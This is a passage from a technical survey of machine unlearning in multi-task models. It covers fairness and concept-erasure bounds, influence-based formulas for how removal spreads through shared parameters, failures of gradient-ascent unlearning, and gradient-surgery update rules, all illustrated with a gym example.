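At the gym, the base rates are 0.3 for older members and 0.8 for younger ones, so the two groups' error rates must sum to at least 0.5. Take 100 members from each group. If the model predicts lifting for 30 people in each, it can be right about every older member, but it must miss at least 50 of the 80 younger lifters. If it predicts lifting for 80 in each, it must wrongly include at least 50 older members. If it predicts lifting for 55 in each, it must make at least 25 mistakes in each group. In every case at least 50 of the 200 predictions are wrong, an average error of at least 25%, and neither a better algorithm nor more data can lower that minimum.

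The bound gives both groups the same weight regardless of size, so a low overall error rate can hide a high error rate in the smaller group. If nine in ten members were over fifty, the gym could have an overall error rate of 5% while being right about all of them and wrong about half of the younger members.

Accepting partial independence lowers the minimum error. If the model gives positive answers at rates $q_0$ and $q_1$ in the two groups, the minimum becomes $|p_0-p_1|-|q_0-q_1|$. For example, if those rates are 0.4 and 0.7, the minimum sum of the gym's errors is 0.2.

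Zhao and Gordon also proved a version of this result for internal representations, so it applies to the shared backbone of a multi-task model. If the backbone's representation of members has the same distribution in both age groups, so does the output of every head attached to it. Each task whose base rate differs between the groups then has its own minimum error. Removing an attribute from the backbone can therefore increase the error on several tasks at once, whereas removing it from the output of one head affects only that head's task.

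Their experiment shows that the actual cost can be well above the minimum. They predicted whether adults in the 1994 US census earned at least $50,000 a year, which was true of 31.0% of the men and 11.3% of the women. Full independence from gender would therefore force the two error rates to sum to at least 0.197. An ordinary network already had a sum of 0.275. They then trained further networks against an adversary, a second network that tries to infer gender from the internal representation:

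| Weight on defeating the adversary | Gap in positive predictions | Sum of the two error rates |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.189 | 0.275 |
| 0.1 | 0.190 | 0.278 |
| 1 | 0.113 | 0.286 |
| 5 | 0.032 | 0.295 |
| 50 | 0.028 | 0.360 |

The errors rose as the gap closed, as the theory suggests. But every network's errors were above the minimum from the start, so the bound did not force this rise. The summed error rates increased by 0.020 while most of the gap closed. The last step added 0.065 and barely changed the gap, so that increase looks more like an effect of the training method than a limit set by the data.

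When the base rates are equal, the minimum is zero, so the theorem can't predict whether a method will do damage. *Fundamental Limits and Tradeoffs in Invariant Representation Learning* (2020) describes more fully which combinations of accuracy and independence are possible. Its description is exact for numerical predictions but only partial for classification.

### How much information perfect erasure can keep

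A developer may not know in advance which tasks a representation will serve, and may want to remove an attribute while keeping as much of everything else as possible. Researchers call this concept erasure. *Fundamental Limits of Perfect Concept Erasure* (2025) treats it as a problem about information. A function turns the original representation $X$ into a new one, $Z$, without being told the attribute $A$. Erasure is perfect if $I(Z;A)=0$, which means that no attacker of any kind can learn anything about $A$ from $Z$ alone. The most that $Z$ can then keep is

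$$I(Z;X)=I(Z;X\mid A)\ \le\ H(X\mid A).$$

The equality holds because $Z$ depends on $A$ only through $X$. The information $Z$ carries about $X$ is therefore the sum of its information about $A$, which is zero, and its information about $X$ given $A$. Since $H(X)=H(X\mid A)+I(X;A)$, perfect erasure must lose at least $I(X;A)$, all the information that the representation contained about the attribute.

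The paper illustrates this with four equally likely representations, two for each of two groups. Identifying a representation takes two bits, one of which gives the group. The erasure function maps one member of each group to a new value $z_1$ and the other two to $z_2$. Either value reveals nothing about the group but narrows the four possibilities to two, so $Z$ keeps one bit, the maximum.

This works neatly because the groups have the same probabilities once their members are matched up. In tests on artificial data, the paper's method removed the attribute completely whether or not the groups matched in this way, but it kept the maximum only when they did. The theory assumes finitely many representations, each belonging to only one group. The method also assumes that the developer knows their probabilities. With real text representations, the researchers had to estimate these from samples,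 so the guarantee depends on the accuracy of the estimates.

The maximum is reached when $X$ can be reconstructed exactly from $Z$ and $A$ together. *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* (2026) uses two closely related conditions, reconstruction and independence, to derive guarantees against nonlinear attackers, which are not limited to weighted sums of features.

Keeping as much information as possible does not guarantee that any particular task will still work well. An attribute with two values contains at most one bit, a tiny part of a rich description of a face. But a task that predicts that attribute, or something that almost always accompanies it, may depend entirely on that bit. Zhao and Gordon's bound describes this loss for correlated tasks, while the erasure bound gives only the total amount of information that can survive.

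### Erasure that protects a chosen task

Holstege, Ravfogel and Wouters (2025), in *Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal*, tried to protect one task explicitly. They aimed only to defeat linear classifiers. A linear classifier cannot predict an attribute better than a constant guess when the attribute has zero covariance with every feature, meaning that no feature tends to rise or fall with it. Their method, SPLICE, imposes this condition while leaving the covariance between the features and the chosen task's label exactly as it was:

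$$\text{Cov}(Z,A)=0,\qquad \text{Cov}(Z,Y)=\text{Cov}(X,Y).$$

Both conditions can hold even when the task and attribute are correlated, as long as the two do not correspond to the same directions in the representation. When both labels are binary, each corresponds to a single direction, and the method fails only if those directions are parallel. This does not contradict Zhao and Gordon, because zero covariance is much weaker than independence, and a nonlinear classifier may still recover the attribute.

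SPLICE also loses its advantage in the common situation where a developer fits a new linear classifier to the erased representation without penalising large weights. Holstege and colleagues prove that, in this case, every method that removes the same directions leads to the same predictions. SPLICE can help when the developer penalises large weights or keeps the existing classifier, as in a multi-task model whose heads stay fixed.

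He, Li and colleagues (2026) argue in *Erasing the Wrong Thing* that erasing an attribute across the whole population is often the wrong aim. They distinguish what the task label implies about the attribute from what the representation adds. At the gym, knowing that somebody lifts already suggests that they are under fifty. A representation leaks more than this if it separates older from younger members among those who lift, or among those who don't.

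They prove that a representation cannot be at once independent of the attribute, useful for a correlated task and free of this extra leakage. The gym example shows why. Suppose the model's lifting score averages 1 for lifters and 0 for everyone else, in both age groups. The average score is then 0.3 for older members and 0.8 for younger ones, so the score reveals something about age. To make the averages equal, the developer could add 0.25 to every older member's score and subtract 0.25 from every younger member's. Both averages become 0.55, but older lifters now average 1.25 and younger lifters 0.75, so anyone who knows that a member lifts can use the score to guess their age.

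This kind of leakage can happen even when the attributes are uncorrelated. If lifting and age group were like two independent coin tosses, and the representation recorded only whether they matched, it would be impossible to infer age group from the representation alone. But someone who also knew whether the member lifts could infer it with certainty, and in a multi-task model, another head may supply that information.

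He and colleagues tested this conflict on 19,237 chest X-rays. The task was to detect a collapsed lung, and the attribute to hide was a chest tube, which shows the patient has had treatment. About 88% of the images with a tube showed a collapsed lung, compared with 11% of those without. By Zhao and Gordon's bound, if a diagnosis is independent of the tube, its error rates on images with and without tubes must sum to at least 0.77. He and colleagues compared two erasers. One equalises the average representation of images with and without tubes across the whole dataset, and the other does so separately within each diagnosis. In the table, 0.5 means guessing, and 1 means that every image with the condition ranks above every image without it.

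| Test | Original | Erased overall | Erased within each diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collapsed lung, linear classifier | 0.907 | 0.731 | 0.865 |
| Collapsed lung, small neural network | 0.918 | 0.897 | 0.903 |
| Tube, among images with the same diagnosis | 0.870 | 0.771 | 0.767 |

Erasing the tube overall reduced the linear classifier's performance far more than the other method did, without hiding the tube any better among patients with the same diagnosis. The neural network's performance fell little under either method, so the eraser had mostly hidden the correlation from linear classifiers without removing it. Neither method came close to removing all the information about the tube.

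This medical evidence comes from a single pair of labels, and each test set contained only 34 images with a tube and no collapsed lung. The researchers also tried 85 pairs of attributes in photographs of celebrities, where erasing within each class helped the linear classifier mainly when the correlation was strong. Most of the correlations were weak. How much useful information survives erasure also depends on how a model arranges its features. *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure* (Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti, 2026) found that more survived in more capable models, whose representations kept different properties better separated.

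### Which requests these limits govern

The error and erasure bounds apply when a developer wants a prediction or representation to be independent of an attribute across a whole population, as when removing age from a face recognition system. Any retained task that is correlated with age will then have a minimum error, whatever method the developer uses.

Suppose Anna, by contrast, asks the gym to remove the label saying that she lifts free weights but keep her age. Retraining without that label always satisfies her request, so no theorem can show that it is impossible, and the only unavoidable loss comes from training on one label fewer. The model still learns from other members that younger people lift more often, and it may apply that pattern to Anna, as it would if she had never joined.

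Privacy researchers often accept inferences like this. He and colleagues point out that differential privacy, a mathematical standard that limits what a computation can reveal about any one person, allows conclusions about someone that follow from population statistics. The right to erasure covers data about the person who makes the request, so the correlation can presumably remain if the gym had a valid legal ground for using the other members' data. Using the model to guess whether Anna lifts would be a separate use of data about her, and she might have grounds to object to that too.

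Many individual requests can change the correlation itself, sometimes unexpectedly strengthening it. If 20 of the 30 lifters among 100 older members withdraw their lifting labels, only 10 of the remaining 80 labels are positive. The base rate among older members falls from 30% to 12.5%, while the rate among younger members stays at 80%. The retrained reference would therefore learn a stronger link between age and lifting than the original model did.

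The bounds apply to only some requests to remove a whole task. A developer can always retrain without the identification task, and the bounds do not restrict that. But if nobody should be able to read identity from the backbone either, every retained task correlated with identity has to lose some performance.

For hidden attributes, the developer can avoid this forced loss of accuracy by allowing whatever the retained labels imply and removing only the extra leakage. This rule still permits perfect predictions of the retained labels. *Conditional Learning of Fair Representations* (2019) makes a similar point about fairness: requiring equal error rates in two groups does not rule out a perfect predictor, even when their base rates differ. However, allowing whatever the retained labels imply permits more leakage as the number of tasks grows. Lifting alone may reveal only a little about a member's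 age, but lifting, running speed and preferred class together may reveal a great deal, and a model that must predict all three correctly cannot avoid revealing the combination.

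## How removal spreads through shared parameters

Correlated labels limit what any unlearning method can achieve. Shared parameters are a second obstacle, even when two tasks' labels are statistically independent. If both tasks use the same parameters, removing what the model learned for one can change its answers for the other. Huang and colleagues derive a formula for this effect when a developer retrains without the forget set. Methods that use less compute than retraining can cause additional damage, which tends to affect the examples most like the forgotten ones.

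### What retraining changes

Let $L_r(\theta)$ be the model's average loss, or error, on the retained labels, and $L_f(\theta)$ its average loss on the forgotten ones. Let $\rho=|D_f|/|D_r|$ be the ratio of forgotten to retained labels. The original parameters $\theta^*$ minimise $L_r+\rho L_f$, and the retrained parameters $\theta_r$ minimise $L_r$ alone. At a minimum the gradient, the vector of slopes in each parameter, is zero, so

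$$\nabla L_r(\theta^*)+\rho\,\nabla L_f(\theta^*)=0,\qquad \nabla L_r(\theta_r)=0.$$

When $\rho$ is small, the two sets of parameters should be close together. The first equation can then be approximated around $\theta_r$. Let $H$ be the curvature of the retained loss there, a matrix that describes how the gradient changes as the parameters move. Going from $\theta_r$ to $\theta^*$ changes the gradient of $L_r$ from zero to about $H(\theta^*-\theta_r)$, while the gradient of $L_f$ changes little. Substituting these gives

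$$H(\theta^*-\theta_r)+\rho\,\nabla L_f(\theta_r)\approx 0,\qquad\text{so}\qquad \theta_r-\theta^*\approx\rho\,H^{-1}\nabla L_f(\theta_r).$$

This is the distance that retraining moves the parameters. For a single retained label with loss $\ell$, the change in loss is approximately its gradient times that movement:

$$\ell(\theta_r)-\ell(\theta^*)\approx\rho\,\nabla\ell(\theta_r)^\top H^{-1}\nabla L_f(\theta_r).$$

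Huang and colleagues call this result Theorem 1. The error in the approximation is of order $\rho^2$.

The last factor, $\nabla L_f(\theta_r)$, is small if the retrained model already predicts the forgotten labels confidently and correctly. Removing an ordinary photograph with a low memorisation score therefore moves the parameters little. The inverse curvature $H^{-1}$ makes the movement larger in directions that barely affect the retained loss and smaller in directions that affect it strongly. The gradient $\nabla\ell$ determines how the movement affects a particular retained label.

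One formula covers both kinds of interference because the movement is the same for every retained label, and only the retained gradients that multiply it differ. In the gym's case, applying the formula to the label "squatting" on Anna's photograph gives the task-level interference. Adding up its values over the other members' names gives the instance-level interference.

These first-order changes cancel over the whole retain set, because the retained gradients average to $\nabla L_r(\theta_r)$, which is zero. If retraining raises the loss on "squatting", it lowers the loss on other retained labels by the same total amount, to first order. The average retained loss falls slightly, because the retrained model minimises it. This interference therefore cannot be detected from an average over everything retained.

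Tu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Fine-Grained Relatedness in Multitask Learning via Data Attribution*, treat the backbone and the heads separately. Let $\Delta s$ be the change in the shared parameters after the removal of one label, and $\Delta h_k$ the change in the head of a different task $k$. Then, to first order,

$$\Delta h_k=-H_{kk}^{-1}H_{ks}\,\Delta s,$$

where $H_{kk}$ is the curvature within that head and $H_{ks}$ links the head to the shared parameters. Anna's name can therefore affect the action head only by changing the backbone, to which the head then adjusts. A method that edits the backbone but keeps the action head fixed would miss this adjustment, so it could not reproduce retraining exactly.

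### An example with two parameters

Suppose a model has two shared parameters, and

$$H=\begin{pmatrix}1&-0.8\\-0.8&1\end{pmatrix},\quad \nabla L_f=\begin{pmatrix}1\\0\end{pmatrix},\quad \nabla\ell=\begin{pmatrix}0\\1\end{pmatrix},\quad \rho=0.1.$$

The loss on the forgotten labels depends directly on only the first parameter, and the loss on the retained label depends directly on only the second. The two gradients are therefore orthogonal, and a developer who compared them would see no conflict. A remedy that only removes the overlap between gradients would have no effect.

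However, the inverse curvature is

$$H^{-1}=\frac{1}{0.36}\begin{pmatrix}1&0.8\\0.8&1\end{pmatrix}\approx\begin{pmatrix}2.78&2.22\\2.22&2.78\end{pmatrix},$$

so retraining moves the parameters by about $(0.28,\,0.22)$, and the retained label's loss rises by about 0.22. The retained data cause the second parameter to move. Their loss has a curvature of 1.8 when the parameters move apart and only 0.2 when they move together, so when the first parameter rises, the second rises with it. If the off-diagonal entries of $H$ were zero, the retained label's loss would not change. Another retained label with gradient $(0,-1)$ would improve by 0.22, as the cancellation requires.

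Huang and colleagues also ask which change to the parameters achieves a given amount of forgetting at the lowest cost. Let $\delta$ be a step away from the retrained model that raises the forgotten labels' loss by $\gamma$. It raises the average retained loss by about $\tfrac12\delta^\top H\delta$. Writing $g$ for $\nabla L_f(\theta_r)$, the problem is to minimise this cost subject to $g^\top\delta=\gamma$. At the minimum, $H\delta$ must be a multiple of $g$, which leads to their Proposition 1:

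$$\delta^*=\frac{\gamma}{g^\top H^{-1}g}\,H^{-1}g.$$

In the example, the best step is $(\gamma,\,0.8\gamma)$, which raises the average retained loss by $0.18\gamma^2$. Following the plain gradient gives $(\gamma,\,0)$, which raises it by $0.5\gamma^2$, nearly three times as much for the same forgetting. The plain gradient is the best direction only when it is an eigenvector of $H$, a direction that $H$ stretches without turning. Here, the two parameters change by equal amounts along each eigenvector, either in the same direction or in opposite directions.

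### Matching retraining and protecting retained tasks

The step that is best on average is not best for every label. In the example, it raises the retained label's loss by $0.8\gamma$, while the plain gradient, which is worse on average, leaves that loss unchanged to first order. If the label is "squatting" on Anna's photograph, the gym must decide whether to protect that label or move the model in the same direction as retraining.

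Matching retraining is therefore a different aim from leaving the retained tasks unchanged. Theorem 1 describes what retraining does, so even a perfect unlearning method would cause the changes the theorem predicts. The Unlearning Impact Score of Huang and colleagues combines the two aims in partial requests, because it compares only the forgotten task with retraining. An exact copy of the correct retrained model could score worse than a model that left the retained tasks unchanged.

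Keeping the old performance can also do harm. Anna's name may have helped the backbone learn features that improved action recognition on her photograph. If the gym holds that performance at its old level, it may preserve some of the name's influence. Matching a model retrained without the removed data is the more suitable aim when a person has a right to deletion, but protecting the retained tasks may matter more when a developer is only correcting a fault.

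For a single request the difference is usually negligible. With one forgotten label and 19,999 retained ones, the increase of 0.22 in the example would become about 0.0001. Huang and colleagues tested partial requests on indoor scenes by removing one of three labels from 10% of the images, which makes $\rho$ about 0.03. They also removed all the labels from half of the images. That makes $\rho$ equal to 1, so the approximation can no longer be justified by $\rho$ being small.

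### Where the formula may fail

Theorem 1 requires the original model to be at a local minimum, where no small change in the parameters would reduce its loss. Developers often stop training before reaching one. Huang and colleagues trained their original models for a fixed 15 passes through the indoor scenes and 50 through the PASCAL photographs, which does not guarantee that they reached a minimum.

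The derivation also assumes that the retrained parameters are near the original ones. But two training runs can end far apart even on the same data, and Dolgova and colleagues' XOR example showed that a small deletion can make a retrained model rely on a different feature. A formula based on the slope and curvature around one model can't predict such a change.

The curvature $H$ must also be invertible, and Proposition 1 further requires it to be positive in every direction. Large networks often have directions in which the retained loss does not change, so $H$ has no inverse. Nearly flat directions also make the formula unreliable, because it can predict large movements from an approximation meant for small ones. If the off-diagonal entries in the example were $-0.99$ instead of $-0.8$, the formula would predict movements of about 5 in both parameters and an increase in loss of about 5.0.

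When a network fits its training data almost perfectly, its gradients on those data are small, so the formula predicts almost no first-order change there. Interference may then appear mainly on new images. On PASCAL, Huang and colleagues' original and retrained models both scored 1.000 for classifying the retained images, though a perfect score does not prove that the loss is zero. On new images, they scored 0.925 and 0.906.

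Some evidence suggests that formulas of this kind work in simple cases. Tu and colleagues found that their estimates correlated almost perfectly with the results of retraining on small datasets. In *Efficient Estimation of Kernel Surrogate Models for Task Attribution*, Zhang, Duan and Zhang (2026) found a correlation of 0.97 between a similar estimate and the results of retraining after removing single examples in a two-class problem.

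But Zhang and colleagues also found that effects were not always additive, because the influence of one group of training data could depend on which other groups were present. A predictor that allowed for such interactions correlated 25% better with the results of removing individual tasks than additive predictors did. The effect of removing Anna's and Ben's labels together may therefore differ from the sum of their separate effects. Huang and colleagues did not measure the first-order term in their own networks, so their experiments show that interference occurs but do not test the formula's predictions.

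### Gradient ascent can move the wrong way

Finding the inverse curvature of a large network takes a lot of computation, so many methods use the plain gradient. These include gradient ascent on the forgotten data and descent-ascent, which adds ordinary training on the retained data. Mavrothalassitis, Puigdemont and colleagues (2025), in *Ascent Fails to Forget*, argue that these methods often fail because forgotten and retained data are correlated.

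They begin with a forget set $F$ chosen at random. The retrained model has never seen these examples, so it should do about as well on them as on a test set. Their first lemma limits the probability of a large difference:

$$P\big(|\text{Acc}_{\text{test}}-\text{Acc}_F|\ge\varepsilon\big)\le 2e^{-2|F|\varepsilon^2}.$$

With 1,000 forgotten examples, the probability of a gap of five percentage points or more is at most about 1.3%. A method that lowers accuracy on those examples far below test accuracy is therefore almost certainly making the model less like the retrained one. The bound is too weak to be useful for a single example.

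Mavrothalassitis and colleagues study a version of logistic regression, a simple classifier that multiplies each feature by a weight and adds the results. Their version uses a slightly different loss and a penalty on large weights. In their simplest case, each group of examples affects a different weight, and increasing that weight lowers the loss on every example in the group. Descent-ascent minimises the average loss on the retained examples minus the average loss on the forgotten ones, plus the penalty.

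Suppose there are 1,000 examples and 100 must go. Each forgotten example then counts for 1/100 of its average and each retained one for only 1/900, so one forgotten example cancels nine retained ones. If one group has 100 retained and 5 forgotten examples, and the penalty has strength 0.01, their solution gives these values for the group's weight:

| Model | Weight |
|---|---|
| Original | 1.78 |
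| Retrained | 1.81 |
| Descent-ascent | 1.44 |

Retraining raises the weight slightly, because this group loses a smaller share of its examples than the dataset as a whole. Descent-ascent lowers it, because the 5 forgotten examples cancel 45 of the 100 retained ones. Every step towards the descent-ascent solution therefore moves the weight further from its retrained value. Stopping early limits this error, but leaving the weight unchanged would keep it closer to the retrained value.

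If the forgotten examples made up the same share of every group, retraining would leave every weight unchanged, while descent-ascent would drive them all to zero. When the shares are unequal, a group that loses more than its share should have a smaller weight after retraining. Descent-ascent at first moves that weight in the right direction, but then goes too far and makes it negative.

Further training on the retained data may not repair the damage. Mavrothalassitis and colleagues construct a small problem with 14 examples, including four positive examples at the same position. A developer removes two of those four. Retraining keeps the original boundary, which classifies 11 of the 12 remaining examples correctly. In descent-ascent, the two forgotten examples cancel the two retained ones at the same position, as if all four had been removed. The method then favors a boundary that misclassifies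 both retained examples. That boundary is near a local minimum of the retained loss, so further training on the retained data may not move the model away from it.

They also tested both methods on CIFAR-10 with a small image network, using nine forget sets of 10, 100 or 500 images. Three sets were random, and the other six contained images chosen for their strong influence on the model's predictions. For each setting of each method, they produced 100 unlearned models and compared the distribution of their predictions with that of 100 retrained models.

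Most settings either barely changed the model or broke it. On one set of highly influential images, no setting showed any sign of unlearning. On another set, some descent-ascent runs succeeded without breaking the model, but removing 0.2% of the data took about a quarter of the compute needed for retraining. With only ten random images, gradient ascent sometimes appeared to work, but this depended on the learning rate and stopping time, and a developer would not know which to choose without retrained models for comparison.

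These results are good evidence that ascent is unreliable but weaker evidence that correlation is the cause, because the influential images may have differed from the random ones in other ways and the theory covers only very simple models. Mavrothalassitis and colleagues acknowledge that they have not established which correlations do the most harm. Their criticism does not apply to methods based on influence functions, which try to estimate the effect of removing the data instead of making the model worse on it.

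### Damage to similar examples

In *Forgetting Has Neighbors*, Dolgova and Stich (2026) examine which retained examples unlearning harms. They compare each unlearned model with a retrained one, so their measure excludes changes that retraining would also cause. They call the remaining harm "localized collateral forgetting" because it is concentrated in examples that resemble the forgotten ones in the model's internal representation.

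Their first proposition concerns linear regression, which predicts a number by adding weighted features. A developer removes one example with features $x_f$ by taking $T$ steps of gradient ascent of size $\eta$. Each step multiplies the error on that example by the same factor, so after $T$ steps the error has grown by a factor of $G=(1+2\eta\|x_f\|^2)^T$. Part of the change passes to a retained example with features $x_q$, in proportion to the similarity of the two. The retained example's expected squared error then exceeds that of the retrained model by about

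$$\sigma^2\left(\frac{(G-1)\,(x_q\cdot x_f)}{\|x_f\|^2}\right)^2,$$

where $\sigma^2$ is the amount of noise in the data. The approximation improves as the dataset grows.

Suppose both feature vectors have length 1, the step size is 0.05 and the developer takes ten steps. A retained example with similarity 0.9 then has an excess error of about $2.1\sigma^2$, compared with $0.23\sigma^2$ for one with similarity 0.3. The excess error grows exponentially with the number of steps.

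The second proposition covers training on random labels, using logistic regression with more features than examples. With one deleted example and no penalty on large weights, a retained example's score changes by

$$\frac{x_q\cdot x_f}{\|x_f\|^2}$$

times the change in the deleted example's score. If the developer adds a penalty and continues for long enough, every score tends to zero, so the model gives each class a probability of 50% whatever the input. Retraining would not generally do this.

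Adding ordinary training on all the retained data helps only partly. The third proposition shows that, as the penalty becomes very small, the model matches the retrained one on the retained training examples, but it can still differ on new examples that share features with the forgotten ones. A developer who checked only the retained training data would miss this remaining damage.

For their main experiment, Dolgova and Stich removed half of the training images of couches from CIFAR-100 and averaged the results over five runs. The table shows accuracy in per cent.

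| Method | All retained images | Retained couches | Forgotten couches | New couches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retraining | 99.9 | 99.7 | 47.4 | 49.6 |
| Gradient ascent | 98.6 | 66.6 | 68.6 | 31.0 |
| Influence unlearning | 99.6 | 74.6 | 70.6 | 32.0 |
| Random labels | 94.6 | 88.2 | 73.2 | 50.2 |
| SalUn | 94.3 | 81.2 | 67.2 | 43.0 |
| Fine-tuning | 94.1 | 95.2 | 79.0 | 58.6 |
| AMUN | 94.3 | 87.0 | 67.4 | 54.4 |
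| Local Teacher Distillation | 99.4 | 97.4 | 53.4 | 43.0 |

After gradient ascent, the model was 98.6% accurate on the retained images overall but misclassified a third of the retained couches. It was almost equally accurate on retained and forgotten couches, so gradient ascent had made it worse at recognising couches in general, not just the ones to be forgotten. It was still more accurate on the forgotten couches than the retrained model was, so it had not forgotten them enough.

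The contrast was greater when 90% of the couches were removed. Influence unlearning differed from retraining by an average of only 2.9 percentage points across four standard measures, the second-best result. Yet it recognised just 17.6% of the remaining couches, compared with 98.8% for the retrained model. These couches were such a small part of the data that this failure hardly affected overall accuracy.

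Dolgova and Stich blame the answers these methods train the model to give on forgotten examples. Random labels and deliberate errors differ from what a retrained model would predict, and the mismatch spreads to similar examples. Their remedy, Local Teacher Distillation (LTD in the earlier feature comparison), trains a small separate model on the retained images most similar to the forgotten ones. The main model then learns to copy this teacher's predictions on the forgotten images.

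The choice of neighbours made a large difference. When the teacher trained on similar images, the main model's accuracy on forgotten couches was 53.4%, close to the retrained model's 47.4%. When the teacher trained on randomly chosen images, that accuracy was 20.0%. The method took about 227 seconds, compared with 1,559 for retraining. The method did worse after the 90% deletion, when the main model's accuracy on retained couches was 75.6%, 23 points below the retrained model's.

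The experiments covered several other classes and a second dataset with a different type of network, but every forget set contained mostly similar images. A forget set of many unrelated images might need several teachers.

### When the same input must be forgotten and kept

Partial unlearning makes these problems severe because the same input belongs to both the forget set and the retain set. The gym must keep Anna's photograph for action recognition, so the retain set contains an example identical to one in the forget set.

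The formula in Theorem 1 shows how the two labels meet in the backbone. Let $J$ describe how the internal representation of her photograph changes with the backbone's parameters. Let $a$ and $b$ be the gradients of her name's loss and her action label's loss with respect to that representation. The gradients with respect to the backbone's parameters are then $J^\top a$ and $J^\top b$. Leaving aside the heads' own parameters, the retraining effect on "squatting" is approximately

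$$\rho\,b^\top\big(JH^{-1}J^\top\big)a.$$

The name and action labels belong to the same photograph, so both $J$s are the same, and whether the labels interfere depends on whether the tasks use related features of the representation. Removing the name will tend to make the action prediction worse if $a$ and $b$ point in similar directions, and may improve it if they point in opposite directions. For a label on another photograph, one of the $J$s would be different, and the two might have little in common.

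An approximate method can cause more damage than this formula predicts. If gradient ascent distorts the backbone's representation of Anna's photograph to make her name harder to predict, the action head receives the distorted representation. Something similar to the cancellation in the example with 14 points could happen here, with an update for the forgotten label undoing features used to predict the retained label for the same input.

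This is an inference, because neither Mavrothalassitis and colleagues nor Dolgova and Stich tested partial requests. Both groups removed whole examples from single-task models. Separate heads could reduce the damage if the tasks use different features. The gym can also keep training on the label "squatting" during unlearning, which should help preserve the right answer for that photograph.

However, the third proposition of Dolgova and Stich suggests that the correction may not carry over to new photographs of Anna. The gym would need to test action recognition on those too, and compare the results with a model retrained without her name but with her photograph still in the data. The random-set lemma gives no target for how well that retrained model should identify her in the original photograph, because the lemma assumes retraining without the forgotten examples. This model was trained on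 the photograph for action recognition, so it may recognise her more easily there than in a new one.

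## Update rules for conflicting objectives

Researchers who train multi-task models have long faced a similar problem because the tasks share parameters. An update that improves identification at the gym can make action recognition worse, so they looked for update rules that let every task improve. Several unlearning methods borrow these rules and treat forgetting and keeping as two tasks.

### Gradient conflict in training

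*Gradient Surgery for Multi-Task Learning* (Yu, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) compares the gradients $g_1$ and $g_2$ of two tasks' losses with respect to the shared parameters. The gradients conflict when the cosine of the angle between them is negative. A small gradient descent step on one task's loss then raises the other's.

Following the sum of conflicting gradients still reduces the total loss, so conflict alone does no harm. Yu and colleagues argue that it becomes harmful when one gradient is also much larger than the other and the loss curves sharply. The larger gradient then dominates the step. Because of the curvature, its task improves less than predicted from the gradients, and the other task worsens more than predicted.

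Their remedy, gradient surgery, removes the conflicting part of each gradient. If $g_1\cdot g_2<0$, it replaces $g_1$ with

$$g_1-\frac{g_1\cdot g_2}{\|g_2\|^2}\,g_2,$$

does the same for $g_2$ with the roles reversed, and adds the results. Suppose $g_1=(1,0)$ and $g_2=(-1,1)$. Their plain sum is $(0,1)$, which does nothing for task 1 to first order. Surgery turns the two gradients into $(0.5,\,0.5)$ and $(0,1)$, and a small step against their sum, $(0.5,\,1.5)$, lowers both losses.

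For two tasks with convex (bowl-shaped) losses, Yu and colleagues prove that the method reaches either the lowest total loss or a point where the gradients are exactly opposed. At such a point, projection reduces both gradients to zero, so training stops even if the total loss could still fall. They expect this to be rare in practice because gradients estimated from small batches are noisy. *Conflict-Averse Gradient Descent for Multi-task Learning* (2021) criticises the method for having no clear objective at each step. It also notes that the method works well only if it projects the tasks in random order, which suggests that removing the conflicting part of a gradient may not always be right.

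### Which tasks help each other

In *Which Tasks Should Be Learned Together in Multi-task Learning?*, Standley, Zamir and colleagues (2019) measured how tasks affect each other by training networks on every combination of five tasks, using about four million images from 3D scans of buildings. In their smaller network, adding surface normals improved depth estimates by 2.5% compared with training depth alone in a network half the size, but adding depth made the normals 3.6% worse. In a larger network, each task improved the other, depth by 7.1% and normals by 1.2%.

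A depth map determines the surface normals, but Standley and colleagues found that training the two tasks together did not especially help either one. Dependence between labels is therefore a poor guide to how tasks will interact. The results also did not carry over from one network to another, with a correlation of only 0.08 between the smaller and larger networks across all pairs of tasks. When the networks were trained on 5% of the images, most tasks did worse with another task than alone.

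*Efficiently Identifying Task Groupings for Multi-Task Learning* (2021) uses a measure that needs less compute. During training, it records how much one task's loss falls after a step along another task's gradient. To first order, the fall is the step size times $g_1\cdot g_2$, so this affinity measure is closely related to gradient conflict. In a single run on the same image collection, one network for five tasks had a total test loss of 0.594, compared with 0.535 for five separate networks and 0.529 for two networks with tasks grouped by the similarity of their gradients.

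Later work has greatly reduced the computation needed for such measurements. *Scalable Multitask Learning Using Gradient-based Estimation of Task Affinity* (2024) reports 1 to 5 hours of GPU computation in four comparisons, where the 2021 method needed 93 to 306. But a table of task pairs may still miss effects that depend on a third task. The 2026 study by Zhang and colleagues found that the influence of training data was not always additive, which is a reason to expect such effects.

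### Are helpful tasks harder to separate?

There is a simple argument that they should be. Suppose the gym unlearns Anna's name by gradient ascent, taking a step of size $\eta$ along the gradient $g_n$ of the name's loss. If $g_a$ is the gradient for her action label, the loss on that label changes by about

$$\eta\,g_n\cdot g_a.$$

Unlearning the name by gradient ascent reverses the sign of that task's gradient. If the two tasks helped each other in training, the inner product of their gradients was typically positive, so this reversal damages the action prediction. If the tasks conflicted, unlearning the name should improve the action prediction.

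The affinity studies do not test this argument, because they trained models without unlearning anything. Affinities measured during training may also be misleading by the end of training. At a minimum of the original loss, the retained and forgotten gradients satisfy $\nabla L_r=-\rho\nabla L_f$, so a small first ascent step on the forgotten labels lowers the average retained loss. Any early damage must therefore fall on particular labels, such as "squatting" on Anna's photograph, and an affinity averaged over whole tasks could miss it.

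A direct test would train networks on many pairs of tasks, remove some labels from one task in each pair, and compare the damage to the other task with the damage from retraining without those labels. The test would need to be repeated in networks of different sizes, because Standley and colleagues' results carried over so little from one size to another.

### Protecting retained examples one by one

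Gradient surgery treats its tasks alike, which may not suit unlearning. A trained model is already close to its best on the retained data, so a rule that insists on improving both objectives may allow very little forgetting. Zhou, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Utility-Preserving Machine Unlearning with Implicit Gradient Surgery*, therefore modify only the forgetting gradient. Let $g_u$ be the gradient of a loss that falls as the model forgets, and $g_r$ that of the retained loss. The model moves against

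$$d=g_u+\lambda g_r,\qquad \lambda=\max\!\left(0,\ \frac{-g_r\cdot g_u-\varepsilon}{\|g_r\|^2}\right).$$

If the gradients do not conflict, $\lambda$ is zero and the forgetting gradient is unchanged. If they conflict and $\varepsilon=0$, the rule removes the whole conflicting part of the forgetting gradient, so forgetting stops when the two gradients are exactly opposed. A positive $\varepsilon$ lets the retained loss rise a little at each step so that forgetting can continue. Zhou and colleagues also estimate $\lambda$ from recent changes in the retained loss, which avoids computing the two gradients separately.

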